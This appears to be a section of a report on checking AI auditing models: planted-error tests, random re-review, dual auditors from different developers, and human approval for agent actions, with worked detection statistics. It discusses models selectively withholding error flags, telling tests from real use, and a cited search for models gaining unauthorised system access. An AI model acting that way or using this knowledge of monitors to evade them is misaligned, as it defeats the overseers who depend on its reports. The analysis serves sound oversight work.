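Limiting a model's powers doesn't reveal whether it has stopped flagging certain errors, but staff can test for this by planting some. They prepare decisions that contain a known mistake, mix them in with real ones and count how many the model flags. They remove all the planted decisions before they affect anyone.

A modest number of planted errors will reveal a large general decline in the share of errors that the model flags. Suppose that share falls from 60% to 30%. Out of 25 planted errors, the model would flag 15 on average before the fall and 7.5 after it. If the organisation investigates whenever the model flags ten or fewer, it has a 90% chance of catching the fall. If the share hasn't fallen, each test has a 3.4% chance of triggering an investigation anyway, which means about one needless investigation every two and a half years if the organisation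 tests monthly. With 50 planted errors and a limit of 22 flags, the chances are about 99% and 1.6%.

Selective silence is much harder to detect this way. Suppose the share of errors the AI flags falls to 30% for only one kind of error, which makes up a tenth of the total. The overall share then drops from 60% to 57%, and an organisation would need about 2,300 planted errors for a 90% chance of noticing, even if it accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it already suspected that kind of error, planting 25 examples of it would be enough. It should therefore plant errors separately for the decisions where silence would do the most harm, such as wrong refusals.

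The test also assumes that the model treats planted cases like real ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good result is therefore weaker evidence that the model is safe, though a poor result is still a clear reason to act.

This weakness does not arise when people re-examine a random sample of unflagged cases, because the cases are real and can be chosen after the model has finished. In the first worked example, about 4.5% of unflagged decisions are wrong when the model flags 60% of errors, and about 7.6% when it flags 30%. Detecting that change takes far more work this way, since reviewers would need to re-examine roughly 500 unflagged decisions to detect it as reliably as they could with the 25 planted errors. But they would also notice an increase caused by caseworkers becoming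 careless, which planted errors in the model's queue cannot reveal.

Blind review makes it easier to trace a model's failure to flag human errors, because the model has to record its own answer to every case. It can leave an error unflagged only by recording a wrong answer, which later reviewers can check.

#### Auditors from different developers

An organisation could also use two auditing models from different developers, so that one can flag what the other leaves out. If each flags 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they flag 84%. If the second flags only 30% of the errors that the first misses, the total is 72%. The models are likely to miss some of the same errors because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Planting the same errors for both models would show how many they both miss, at least for errors of that kind.

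The second auditor also adds false alarms. If these are independent too, the share of correct decisions that at least one model flags rises from 5% to almost 10%, and the positive predictive value falls from 57% to 49%. Staff who see more false alarms may dismiss more of the correct flags, which would offset some of the gain.

### Work that people cannot decide first

None of these safeguards addresses the most serious objection to AI-checks-human, which is that it covers only decisions people can still make at the speed and volume required. An AI agent that writes software may take thousands of small steps a day. If a person had to decide each step before the agent checked it, there would be little reason to use the agent.

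*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of Anthropic models' activity for cases in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 4,500 people a full year. Instead, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. Correlated errors are a particular concern here because Claude was reviewing other Claude models.

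A partial answer is to require a person's approval for certain actions, such as sending money, deleting records or submitting a form to the police. These actions are far fewer than the steps in an agent's work, and a person asked to approve the Philadelphia tip would probably have stopped it. But this is again an arrangement in which humans check AI decisions. The agent has chosen the action and supplied the reasons for it, so the approver is exposed to automation bias and persuasion.

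Organisations could also slow down and keep people deciding first, at least where the stakes are high. How many extra errors this would cause depends on how good the model is. In the first worked example, people with an auditing model get 7.45% of decisions wrong. If a well-behaved model would get only 2% wrong by itself, keeping people first would add about 55 errors per 1,000 decisions. Whether protection against misalignment is worth those errors depends on how likely a model is to be misaligned and how much harm it could do if it made the decisions. No experiment has measured either for the systems described here.
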